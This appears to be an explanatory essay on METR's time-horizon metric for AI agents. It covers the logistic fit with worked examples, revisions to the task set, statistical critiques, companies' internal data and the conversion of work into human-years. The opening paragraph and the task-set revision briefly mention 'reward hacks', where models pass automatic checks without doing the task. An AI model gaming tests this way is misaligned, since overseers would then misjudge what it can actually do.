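To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. Staff choose the scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in the main set, with limits on time and on how much text it can process. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the process usually takes at least one or two weeks because equipment breaks and reviewers have to look for "reward hacks", in which a model passes the automatic check without doing what the task asked.

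The software used to test a model can affect its measured time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which announced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, compares two testing systems on the same tasks. OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on the older system and 78 minutes on its replacement.

After the runs, METR has a human time for each task and a record of how often the model succeeded at it. It fits a logistic curve to these results:

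log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the human time in minutes, *p* is the model's predicted chance of success, and the logarithm on the left is the natural logarithm. *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success, so a probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4. *a* measures how well the model does on one-minute tasks, for which log₂(*t*) is zero. *b* measures how quickly its success declines as tasks get longer, because each doubling of the human time lowers the logarithm of the odds by *b*.

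The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that this assumption fails for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI.

### A worked example

Suppose METR's fit for a hypothetical model gives *a* = 5 and *b* = 0.6. Each doubling of human time then multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55.

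To find the 50% horizon, we set *p* to 0.5. The odds are then 1 and their logarithm is 0, so 0 = 5 − 0.6 log₂(*t*). This gives log₂(*t*) = 8.33, and *t* is about 323 minutes, or 5.4 hours. For the 80% horizon, the odds are 4 and their logarithm is 1.39, so log₂(*t*) = (5 − 1.39) / 0.6 = 6.02, and *t* is about 65 minutes.

| Human time of the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% |
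| 15 minutes | 93% |
| 65 minutes | 80% |
| 5.4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 41% |
| 40 hours | 15% |

The model's chance of success declines gradually as tasks get longer, so it has a fair chance at tasks well beyond its 50% horizon and still fails at some much shorter ones. For an employer who needs the work to be right four times out of five, the relevant figure is the 80% horizon of 65 minutes rather than the 50% horizon of 5.4 hours.

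Two models with the same 50% horizon can have different 80% horizons. A second model with *a* = 3.33 and *b* = 0.4 would have the same 50% horizon as the first, but its 80% horizon would be only 29 minutes, because its results depend less on task length.

The still stricter 99% horizon is hard to measure. For the first model it would be about a minute and a half, so testers would need many very short tasks to find it, and a few faulty tasks could change the result completely. METR gives these reasons for not publishing 99% horizons.

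A 50% chance of success can mean that a model succeeds on half its attempts at every task, or that it always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest. Real models fall between these two cases. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore help with only some of its failures.

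None of these figures measures how long the model works. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go and have to look up less.

### Seven months, then four

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates. The horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019, to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. This 1,500-fold increase is about ten and a half doublings in six years, or one every seven months.

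In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a task was easy to cheat on. It then calculated new time horizons for 14 models.

| Model | First set, minutes (95% interval) | Larger set, minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
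| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% although the model was the same. METR attributes such changes mainly to random variation between runs and to the new tasks, which it thinks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A time horizon therefore depends on the task distribution, like every other comparison with people.

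The trend changed as well, because the older models' horizons got shorter and the newer ones' got longer. The doubling time measured from 2023 onward fell from 165 days to 131, and from 2024 onward it fell from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period from 2019 it remained about seven months, but METR had to reuse its old results for the earliest models.

METR also raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for the best models more precise, though the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval was still more than twice its estimated horizon. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimated times for the other 26.

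The larger task set was soon inadequate. In January, Ajeya Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but concluded that her forecast had been much too cautious.

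METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the same winter, calls the larger set nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost every task in it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that saturation also makes the results more sensitive to the statistical analysis. That month METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less.

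METR's horizon for a model is the length of task, in human time, that the model completes half the time. Measuring it requires plenty of tasks that the model fails. If the model succeeds at most tasks of every length, the 50% point lies near or beyond the longest ones, and the estimate depends on the results of a few tasks. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

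A month later METR could not set an upper limit at all for Claude Mythos 5, because the model did too well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks in tests before its release (METR, 2026). METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. On a more open-ended research task, the model had made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

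### The update of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested publicly available models on abilities that matter for automating AI research and development. The update includes tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

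The human times for the new long tasks are estimates. These are hard to avoid, because timing three people on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of skilled work, and more if some of them fail and have to be replaced. Experts can estimate how long a task would take in far less time, but they may be wrong by a large factor, which makes the measured horizon wrong too. If the tasks labelled as 40 hours really take 20, a model that succeeds at half of them has a horizon of 20 hours rather than 40. The horizons of the strongest models depend most on these long tasks, whose human times are the ones METR is least sure of.

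Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon now doubles about every 110 days, or grows tenfold each year. Ngo had guessed that *t* would take a year and a half to grow tenfold.

These figures fit METR's earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. Doubling every 3.6 months would bring the longest horizon to about 46 hours, slightly more than a work week of about 40 hours, in early September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The new doubling time, about 110 days, lies between the 131 days METR had calculated for models since 2023 and the 89 days for models since 2024, so it is not evidence that growth has sped up again. A 40-hour horizon is at the top of the range Cotra gave in January,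 though her forecast referred to the older tasks.

At METR's usual standard, a model with a horizon of a work week finishes only about half of the tasks that take people that long. If its success rate fell as quickly as in the worked example as tasks got longer, its 80% horizon would be about eight hours, or one working day.

The results were weaker on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. They were well qualified to do so because METR designs evaluations itself, and they considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

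Models still improved at designing evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for those of a year earlier. Faisal reports instead that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Either way, a design can be close to METR's bar and still be of no use to its staff, so the bar must be lower than what its staff would find useful. Nobody can convert the improvement into a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

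Training methods may explain part of the gap. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that succeed. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check millions of answers. It is much harder to apply to choosing a new research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. METR's software tasks also have automatic checks, so the horizon is based on the kind of work where this training is most effective.

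In the same week, OpenAI reported a similar gap in its own data. Its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set. People disagree about the reason. The models may have poor judgement, they may lack knowledge that the employees take for granted, or the employees' standards may be stricter than those of an automatic test.

The judgement tasks are further evidence that the length of a particular task is a poor guide to its difficulty. Models that complete week-long software projects still assess philosophical arguments worse than people do, even though a person can assess one in far less than a week.

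### How a time horizon differs from a *t*-AGI level

The two measures are both expressed in human time but differ in almost everything else, so a model with a one-week horizon is not necessarily a one-week AGI.

| | Time horizon | *t*-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity | Most cognitive tasks |
| Standard | Success at a set rate, usually 50% | Better than most experts who have time *t* |
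| People | Skilled contractors who are new to the project | Experts, who may be insiders |
| How to find the level | Read it off a fitted curve | Find the longest *t* at which the system wins |

A success rate of 50% may be better or worse than most experts achieve. Suppose a model succeeds at half of a set of eight-hour tasks. If experts who have eight hours succeed at 90% of them, then 45% of the time an expert succeeds at a task and the model fails, and 5% of the time the reverse happens. If experts succeed at 20% of the tasks, the model does better 40% of the time and worse 10%. The model's horizon could be eight hours in both cases, because METR calculates human time from successful attempts only.

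METR's tasks also have a pass mark, so a barely adequate program counts as much as an excellent one. Ngo's definition requires the system's work to be better than the experts', which someone has to judge. This is a stricter test for current systems, since METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when graders assess their work as a whole than when an automatic check scores it.

Ngo's definition does not specify what people know before the timing starts, which was the source of his dispute with Byrnes. METR times contractors who have little or no knowledge of the project, and it advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Newcomers usually need more time than insiders for the same task, so METR's horizons are longer than they would be if insiders had set the times. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not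 mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced professional's ordinary work.

The fitted curve also gives a level to systems that do well on one-day tasks but badly on one-hour tasks, which Ngo's definition cannot classify. METR's formula gives a single horizon whenever *b* is above zero because it assumes that success declines steadily as tasks get longer. An unusual weakness on one-hour tasks would therefore appear only as a poor fit between the curve and the results.

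The choice of tasks probably makes the largest difference. METR applied its method to nine benchmarks covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving cars, and found in July 2025 that horizons differed between them but grew at generally similar rates. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the range is a factor of 1,000, a model with a 40-hour horizon on the tasks it does best has a horizon of less than two and a half minutes on those it does worst. A *t*-AGI has to win at most cognitive tasks, so a system's level depends on how it does on tasks in the middle of that range, and software is probably near the top.

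## Whether human time is a good measure of difficulty

Any definition of AGI in hours, months or years of human work assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. It also assumes that difficulty rises evenly, so that an AI has to improve as much to get from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks as from ten hours to a hundred. In METR's data on software tasks, longer tasks are harder for AI on average, but the difficulty does not rise evenly.

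### Converting human time into AI difficulty

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks in METR's larger set. They used item-response theory, which estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together, from the record of who answered what correctly. It then predicts the chance of a correct answer from the gap between ability and difficulty. Here the AI systems are the test-takers and the tasks are the questions:

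log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *βθ*

*α* measures the AI's ability, *θ* is the task's difficulty, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as difficulty rises. METR assumes *θ* is log₂(*t*), where *t* is the human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated a spline, a smooth curve that converts human time into difficulty. The curve can never fall, but it can be steep in some places and nearly flat in others.

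The spline was close to METR's straight line for most task lengths, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3. To check that the flat stretch was not an accident of fitting, the researchers repeatedly fitted their models to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. The spline models did better than the straight-line model on all 12 measures of accuracy, although for most individual AI systems the difference was within the margin of error.

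Nguyen and Fithian do not explain the flat stretch. It may occur because people spend much of a ten-minute task reading instructions, looking things up and typing, none of which is hard for a language model.

Whatever its cause, the flat stretch means that equal multiples of time don't always reflect equal gains in ability. Suppose difficulty rises by 1 point between 12 seconds and 2 minutes, by only 0.1 points between 2 and 30 minutes, and by another 1 point between 30 minutes and 5 hours. An AI with a two-minute horizon would need to improve by only 0.1 points to reach 30 minutes, a fifteenfold increase. Another 0.1 points would take it only to about 38 minutes. Yet on a logarithmic chart such as METR's, a rise from 2 to 30 minutes looks as large as one from 30 minutes to seven and a half hours.

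The correction matters most for six AI systems, mainly from the time of GPT-4, whose horizons METR put between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these systems lie outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the straight line and the spline give nearly the same horizons, so the flat stretch is no reason to distrust recent ones. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted the ability scores *α* on a suitable scale, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. The chart is therefore a good record of how AI systems' ability at these tasks has grown, even where its figures in minutes are wrong.

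Human time also leaves much of the variation in difficulty unexplained. Nguyen and Fithian consider human time a good predictor if it accounts for about half of that variation. It does so across METR's tasks overall, but the unexplained half can be large. If an AI's chance of success depended only on human time and its repeated runs at a task were independent, it would succeed every time or fail every time in about 60% of cases. The actual figure is 83%, so something about a task other than its length often decides the outcome. Steven Byrnes made a similar argument against *t*-AGI.

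None of METR's 228 tasks is longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the curve stays straight beyond that. If it had another flat stretch between, say, one week and three months, a small improvement would lengthen horizons sharply, while a steep stretch there would slow their growth for years. Jonas Moss reached a similarly cautious conclusion in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* after fitting four reasonable models of growth to METR's data. The models fitted almost equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely.

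### Errors in the human times

Nguyen and Fithian take METR's human times as given, but many of them are rough. Typically about four people attempted each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate, as it did for 26 of the 31 longest tasks in the January 2026 set. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. By METR's model of these errors, averaging four successful attempts reduces the factor of three to about 1.6, but this averaging does not apply to expert estimates.

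Random errors of this size can make models look more capable than they are. If experts estimate the length of a hundred tasks that really take four hours, about ten of their estimates will be above 16 hours. In a set with few tasks that really take 16 hours, many of the tasks labeled as 16 hours will be shorter, and a model that completes them will get credit for longer tasks than it did. METR tried to estimate the effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that correcting for the noise would shorten the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as small as 0% or as large as 60%. As a cruder check, it treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent horizons by 10–15%.

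Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect, because the people who gave up would probably have needed longer than those who finished. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts in November 2026, horizons rose by 28–47%. The correction for noise is about as large, so the two errors may largely offset each other.

ErnestScribbler also tested how differences in the time people take affect the horizons. Carrying the uncertainty in human times through the calculation widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 12 hours could then really be 5 hours or 28.

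Doubling times, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every variation, because they depend on the ratios between models' horizons. If METR's contractors were all twice as slow as typical engineers, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the ratios would stay the same.

This protection fails if the error depends on the length of the task, as it would if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. Suppose the people who did one-hour tasks were typical, but a typical engineer would have needed 32 hours for the 16-hour tasks. A rise in the horizon from one hour to 16 would then be four doublings in METR's figures but five in typical engineers' time, so the true doubling time would be a fifth shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

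METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the human times or the statistics. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on all its tasks, but only 7 hours and 11 minutes on the tasks it had never published. Most of the difference came from a handful of public machine-learning problems in RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these problems, where its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of them, and METR suspects that the model is good at this type of optimisation problem.

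A model's measured horizon can also fall when its results improve. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered its predictions for long tasks. METR (2026) also notes that improving on tasks that a model completes only 20% of the time can shorten its 80% horizon. Small differences between two models' horizons are therefore poor evidence of which is more capable.

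### Comparing AI with human success rates

People also often fail at METR's tasks. If METR measured its contractors as it measures AI, they would have a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. METR times only the people who finish a task, so an eight-hour task is one that took those people eight hours. Most people who try a task of that length do not finish it.

The 1.5-hour figure describes a particular group of contractors under particular terms of payment, and doesn't show that people in general can't reliably do longer work. The contractors were new to each project, and METR has played down their success rates because the contractors had too little incentive to persist with long tasks. An employee who has to finish a project by Friday will usually ask colleagues, work late and try again.

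Still, the figure makes it unclear why an AI should have to succeed half the time at every task length. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing an AI's success rate with the contractors' at each length instead, and defining its horizon as the longest task at which it is more reliable than they are. GPT-5's horizon was 4.5 hours by this measure, compared with 2.3 hours at a 50% success rate.

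There is a good argument for the proposal. METR's fitted curve for the contractors gives them a 22% chance of success on 16-hour tasks, and extending it gives about 3% on tasks that take a month. An AI that completed 30% of the month-long tasks would fail METR's usual standard of 50% success, yet it would succeed about ten times as often as the curve predicts for the contractors. The comparison is also closer to *t*-AGI, since Ngo's definition requires the system to beat people rather than reach a fixed success rate. On this measure, horizons had doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for 50% horizons over the same period.

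That growth rate is much less reliable than the argument for the measure. METR's formula roughly reproduces the contractors' success rates with *a* = 2.6 and *b* = 0.4. An AI with different values is as reliable as the contractors at the task length *t* where log₂(*t*) = (*a* − 2.6) / (*b* − 0.4). As *b* approaches 0.4, the denominator approaches zero and this horizon becomes enormous. The four hypothetical models below have the same 50% horizon of 5.4 hours, but their success declines with task length at different rates.

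| *a* | *b* | 50% horizon | The AI is more reliable than the contractors up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0.60 | 5.4 hours | 68 hours |
| 4.17 | 0.50 | 5.4 hours | About 900 hours |
| 3.75 | 0.45 | 5.4 hours | About 140,000 hours |
| 3.33 | 0.40 | 5.4 hours | No limit |

The title of a later discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, suggests that something like this happened with real data. That horizon is about 840,000 years. The proposal's author replied that METR needs better human baselines and that the horizons are quite sensitive to them, but that a stronger baseline only changes when AI reaches human level from early to late 2026.

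That date depends on the trend in *b*, which the author concedes is noisy. In METR's tests, predictions for unfamiliar tasks were most accurate when METR gave every AI the same *b*. This suggests that much of the apparent difference in *b* between models is noise, and that a measure based on those differences will mostly magnify that noise.

Researchers comparing AI with people can avoid the problem by reporting both success rates at a task length that testers have tried. On eight-hour tasks, for example, the first model in the table would succeed 41% of the time and the contractors about 28%. Neither this comparison nor the data cover tasks that take a month.

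### Differences between subject areas

Even perfect data on how long software tasks take people would not show that human time is a good measure of difficulty for other tasks. When METR applied its method to questions about videos, it found little correlation between how long people needed and whether AI succeeded, and it doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure for those questions. Nguyen and Fithian also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time was a weak predictor of AI success across a wide range of paid work.

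A weak link between time and difficulty affects how fast horizons grow as well as how long they are. To double its horizon, a model has to raise its success rate at the old horizon from 50% to about 65% if *b* = 0.6, but only to 52.5% if *b* = 0.1. A slight improvement therefore looks like rapid growth in a field where task length hardly matters. METR's finding that horizons grew at similar rates in different fields does not imply that AI's success rates improved equally fast in all of them.

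Epoch AI found signs that AI progress had recently accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check. A doubling time measured on software tasks is a particularly risky basis for predicting progress on such work.

For robots, human time may be the wrong measure of a task's difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that some other property of the task might predict difficulty better. An adult can tie a shoelace in a few seconds because they practised for weeks as a child and have hands that evolved for gripping, but neither makes the task easy for a robot.

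### Work judged as a whole

The standard for success can matter as much as the subject of the task. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real requests for changes to software projects. The model's code passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and decided that none was good enough to add to the project without further work.

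The sample of 15 is small, but chance is unlikely to explain the result. If 38% of the model's changes had been usable, a random sample of 15 would contain no usable changes less than once in a thousand times. The true rate could still have been as high as 18%, so the experiment does not show that the model never produced usable changes.

A stricter standard also lengthens the human time, because people take longer to write code that a maintainer will accept than code that merely passes the tests. This partly offsets the model's lower success rate, so a fixed discount can't convert an automatically scored horizon into a stricter one. The effect on growth is also uncertain. If maintainers always accepted the same share of the code that passes, both kinds of horizon would grow at about the same rate. If they accept a larger share from newer models, the stricter horizons are growing faster than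 METR's automatically scored ones.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025. The latest Remote Labor Index results show that AI can now produce some finished work.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have both published data on how well AI agents do real work for their staff. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's agents completed research tasks without human intervention.

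| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), longer tasks were also harder for AI agents, so the link between length and difficulty isn't limited to METR's tests. But the type of work matters at least as much as its length. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the complex code that runs a finished model.

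METR's formula gives approximate horizons from the table if the middle of each band (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) represents all the tasks in it. Under that assumption, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon was roughly 15 minutes in both months. These are crude estimates from two points, and the 80% figure is far below the two-hour tasks it is based on. Still, they show that the same data can suggest fast growth at one success rate and almost none at another.

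The technology writer Ramez Naam chose 80% in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares the companies' internal horizons with extrapolations from METR's chart. To estimate METR horizons for recent models, Naam converted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on September 1, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons must therefore be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

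Naam concludes that charts like METR's badly mislead people about what AI can do at work, and that the gap between benchmark results and performance at work is widening. Some gap clearly exists, though its size is much less certain. Naam attributes it to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks over messy ones, an explanation that fits METR's experience with code review.

The ratios of 133 and 177 are the least convincing. They compare a company's internal results with the best model available anywhere, so part of the difference comes from comparing different models. The 26.7-hour figure was also converted from other benchmarks, not measured by METR. In METR's data for Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about ten times the 80% horizon. If the same held for a model with a 50% horizon of one work week, its 80% horizon would be about four hours, or 20 times OpenAI's internal figure. At a 50% success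 rate, the ratio of a work week to 2.2 hours is about 18.

Even a ratio of 20 compares different quantities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company estimated how long its researchers' tasks would take humans and did not time anyone. A separate AI agent classified each outcome, and OpenAI excluded uncertain ones. Where METR timed people, they were new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know their systems well, the same task gets a shorter human time at OpenAI than at METR.

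The two organisations also treat human help differently. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and nobody intervenes. At OpenAI, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report. Some of these interventions will have rescued a failing agent, while others may only have supplied a detail the researcher had forgotten to mention or changed the plan. The October success rates exclude all such tasks, so they probably understate what the agents could have done with complete instructions.

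Impossible requests are another complication, raised by some of Naam's critics. For example, a researcher may ask an agent to fix an experiment that cannot work. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The effect on a 50% horizon would be far smaller, since the agent would need to complete only 59% of the others. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes may therefore reflect the quality of the requests as well as the ability of the agents. Twelve minutes is also within the 2-to-30-minute range where human time hardly predicts difficulty on METR's tasks. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, a small change in success rates could change the horizon, and every ratio based on it, severalfold.

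Comparisons over time can also mislead, because researchers choose which tasks to give an agent. OpenAI reports that its researchers now delegate longer and more high-level work than they did at the start of 2026. If they also delegate harder tasks of the same length as agents improve, success rates in each band will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but they are tasks that nobody needed done.

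## From working hours to human-years

The time horizons of AI systems have grown from seconds to about a work week, and forecasters now discuss horizons of months and years. A human-year is the work one person does in a year, or about 2,000 hours.

Like the hours METR uses, human-years are a familiar unit that measures ability by degree rather than as a yes or no. Unlike benchmark scores, they also have no upper limit. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that no system can legitimately score much above 93% on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors.

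Human-years are also easy to compare with wages and budgets. METR pays the programmers it times at least $50 an hour, so a human-year of their work costs at least $100,000. OpenAI compares its internal use of AI agents with the cost of human labour. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Part of its definition of the term is that the system can manage well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

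If human-years were a common unit of work, ten human-years of research would be worth the same whether they came from one person, ten people or a data centre. This would require a way to count any piece of work in human-years. The years would also have to add up across people and across time, and AI output would have to convert into them at a stable rate.

### Counting the work

Counting output works well for routine jobs. If a person translates 2,500 words a day and works 250 days a year, 6.25 million words are ten human-years of work.

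Research is harder to count in human-years, because they measure effort rather than results. Suppose 100 mathematicians each spend a year on the same conjecture and one of them proves it. The organisation that paid them would count 100 human-years. METR's method would give one, because it averages only successful attempts. An AI system that proved the conjecture could reasonably be described as having done either a one-year task or 100 human-years of work. METR's method would give no figure for a conjecture that nobody had yet proved, because there would be no successful attempt to time.

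### One person for a century or 5,000 people for a week

A hundred human-years is 200,000 hours, which people can supply in very different ways.

| People | Time each | Pairs who may need to coordinate | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 0 | None that anyone could test, since a career lasts about 40 years |
| 100 | 1 year | 4,950 | Writing a large program |
| 5,000 | 1 week | About 12.5 million | Checking 200,000 documents that take an hour each |

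Five thousand people can transcribe an archive in a week, but they cannot find out in that time whether a drug still works after six months. One person can develop an idea for decades but will master only a few fields, while a hundred people can bring a hundred kinds of expertise and catch each other's mistakes. None of these arrangements is better than the others at everything, so no conversion rate between them would hold for all kinds of work.

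Ngo avoids the problem by specifying the number of people and the length of time separately. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he defines a (*t*,*n*)-AGI as a system that beats any group of *n* people working together on tasks for time *t*. A (1 year, 100)-AGI and a (1 week, 5,000)-AGI both outperform groups that supply about 100 human-years, but they meet different standards. Ngo uses the notation mainly for superintelligence, which he pictures as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

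The classic argument against multiplying people by time comes from Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he argued that a project's cost depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but its progress does not. People and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without communicating, as in picking cotton. Software development requires communication, and Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers, someone has to divide the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. Among *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling a team from five to ten raises the pairs from 10 to 45.

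For example, suppose five programmers have ten person-months of work left, which would take them two months. Their manager adds five more programmers. In the first month the newcomers produce nothing and the original five spend half their time training them, so the team completes 2.5 person-months of work and has 7.5 left. Dividing the work again adds 3 person-months, which brings the remaining work to 10.5. The ten programmers then lose 30% of their time to coordination, so they complete 7 person-months of work each month and need another month and a half. The project takes two and a half months instead of two and uses 25 person-months instead of 10.

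Some of this overhead would be smaller for AI systems. A new copy of an agent can start with the same files and notes as the copies already at work, and nobody has to spend a month training it. But someone still has to divide the project, and some projects cannot be divided.

### A year deep or a year's worth

METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people can easily divide them up. It treats a search for a few facts in ten million words of text the same way.

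Computer scientists make a similar distinction when they run a program on many processors. A program's *work* is the total time of all its steps, and its *span* is the time of the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. If a project has *W* hours of work and a span of *D* hours, *n* equally skilled people need at least *W*/*n* hours or *D* hours, whichever is longer. Each of these invented projects contains one human-year of work:

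| Project | Span | Shortest time for 10 people | Shortest time for 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 separate one-hour problems | 1 hour | 200 hours | 1 hour |
| A large program | 200 hours | 200 hours | 200 hours |
| A proof in which every step depends on the last | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

The proof is a single task that takes a year of work, while the one-hour problems are separate tasks that add up to a year. An AI system with a one-hour horizon could solve about half of the one-hour problems and still have almost no chance of finishing the proof.

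Most real projects are more like the large program, and Cotra thinks that work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Debugging one failing test is nearly impossible to split among several people, because each step depends on everything before it. A simple browser game takes a day, and one person would probably finish it fastest. In a month-long project such as an online shop, one person can build the checkout while another builds the stock records. Cotra suspects that many software projects of several person-months are really "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". A mathematician's year of work on a hard conjecture may be one of the few year-long tasks that don't break down into shorter ones.

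If an extreme version of this were true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep a project of any size going. Some would plan, others would carry out the pieces, and none would have to understand the whole. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since people benefit a lot from an overview of the project that their task lists don't capture. She suggests that dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs the overview might take two months. The planning agent would then need a two-month horizon, which is only about 1.6 doublings short of six months, so division would bring such projects forward by less than half a year at the current doubling rate. She adds that agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more documentation than any human team would, which could make division work better for them than it does for people.

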